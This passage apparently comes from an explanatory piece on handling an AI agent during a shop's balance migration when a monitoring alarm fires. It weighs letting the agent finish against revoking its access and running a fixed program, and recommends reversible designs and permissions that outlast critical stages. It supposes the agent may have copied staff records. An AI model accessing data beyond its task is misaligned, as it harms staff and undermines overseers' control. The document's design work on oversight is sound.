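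| Withdraw the agent's access and let a fixed program finish | 04:00 | $2,000 | None, if the program is correct |

Stopping and reopening the checkout is the most dangerous choice because the old software treats balances stored in cents as dollars. A customer's $20 credit, stored as 2,000, would be treated as $2,000. Stopping and keeping the checkout closed avoids this but costs at least $8,000 more than finishing.

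Letting the agent finish is reasonable only if the alarm is unlikely to be serious. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real and *H* the harm the agent would then do in the remaining hour. Finishing costs $2,000 + *pH*, while restoring the backup and repeating the job costs $7,000, so finishing is cheaper when *pH* is below $5,000. If one such alarm in 20 is real, finishing is cheaper only when the harm would be less than $100,000. If the agent copied the staff records, the harm could easily exceed that.

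The fixed program avoids this choice. It converts the remaining accounts and reopens the checkout, but it cannot read staff records or choose other actions. It plays the same role as a vehicle's backup controller, so someone has to write and test it before the migration starts. If the alarm had concerned the conversion itself, for example because balances were coming out wrong, running the program would not be safe and restoring the backup would be better.

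An expiring permission could cause the same damage without any alarm. If the agent's permission to write lasted 20 minutes, it would run out at 02:20 with 2,000 accounts converted. Before a stage that must not stop halfway, the harness should therefore confirm that the permission will outlast the stage with time to spare. If it won't, the agent should not start the stage.

A better migration can stop partway without danger. The agent can leave the dollar balances alone and write the amounts in cents to a new column. If anything stops the agent at 03:00, the old column is still complete and the checkout can reopen at once with the old software. Once all 12,000 new values have passed a check, the shop can switch to the new software in a single step. Only deleting the old column would then be hard to reverse, and that can wait until the engineer arrives.
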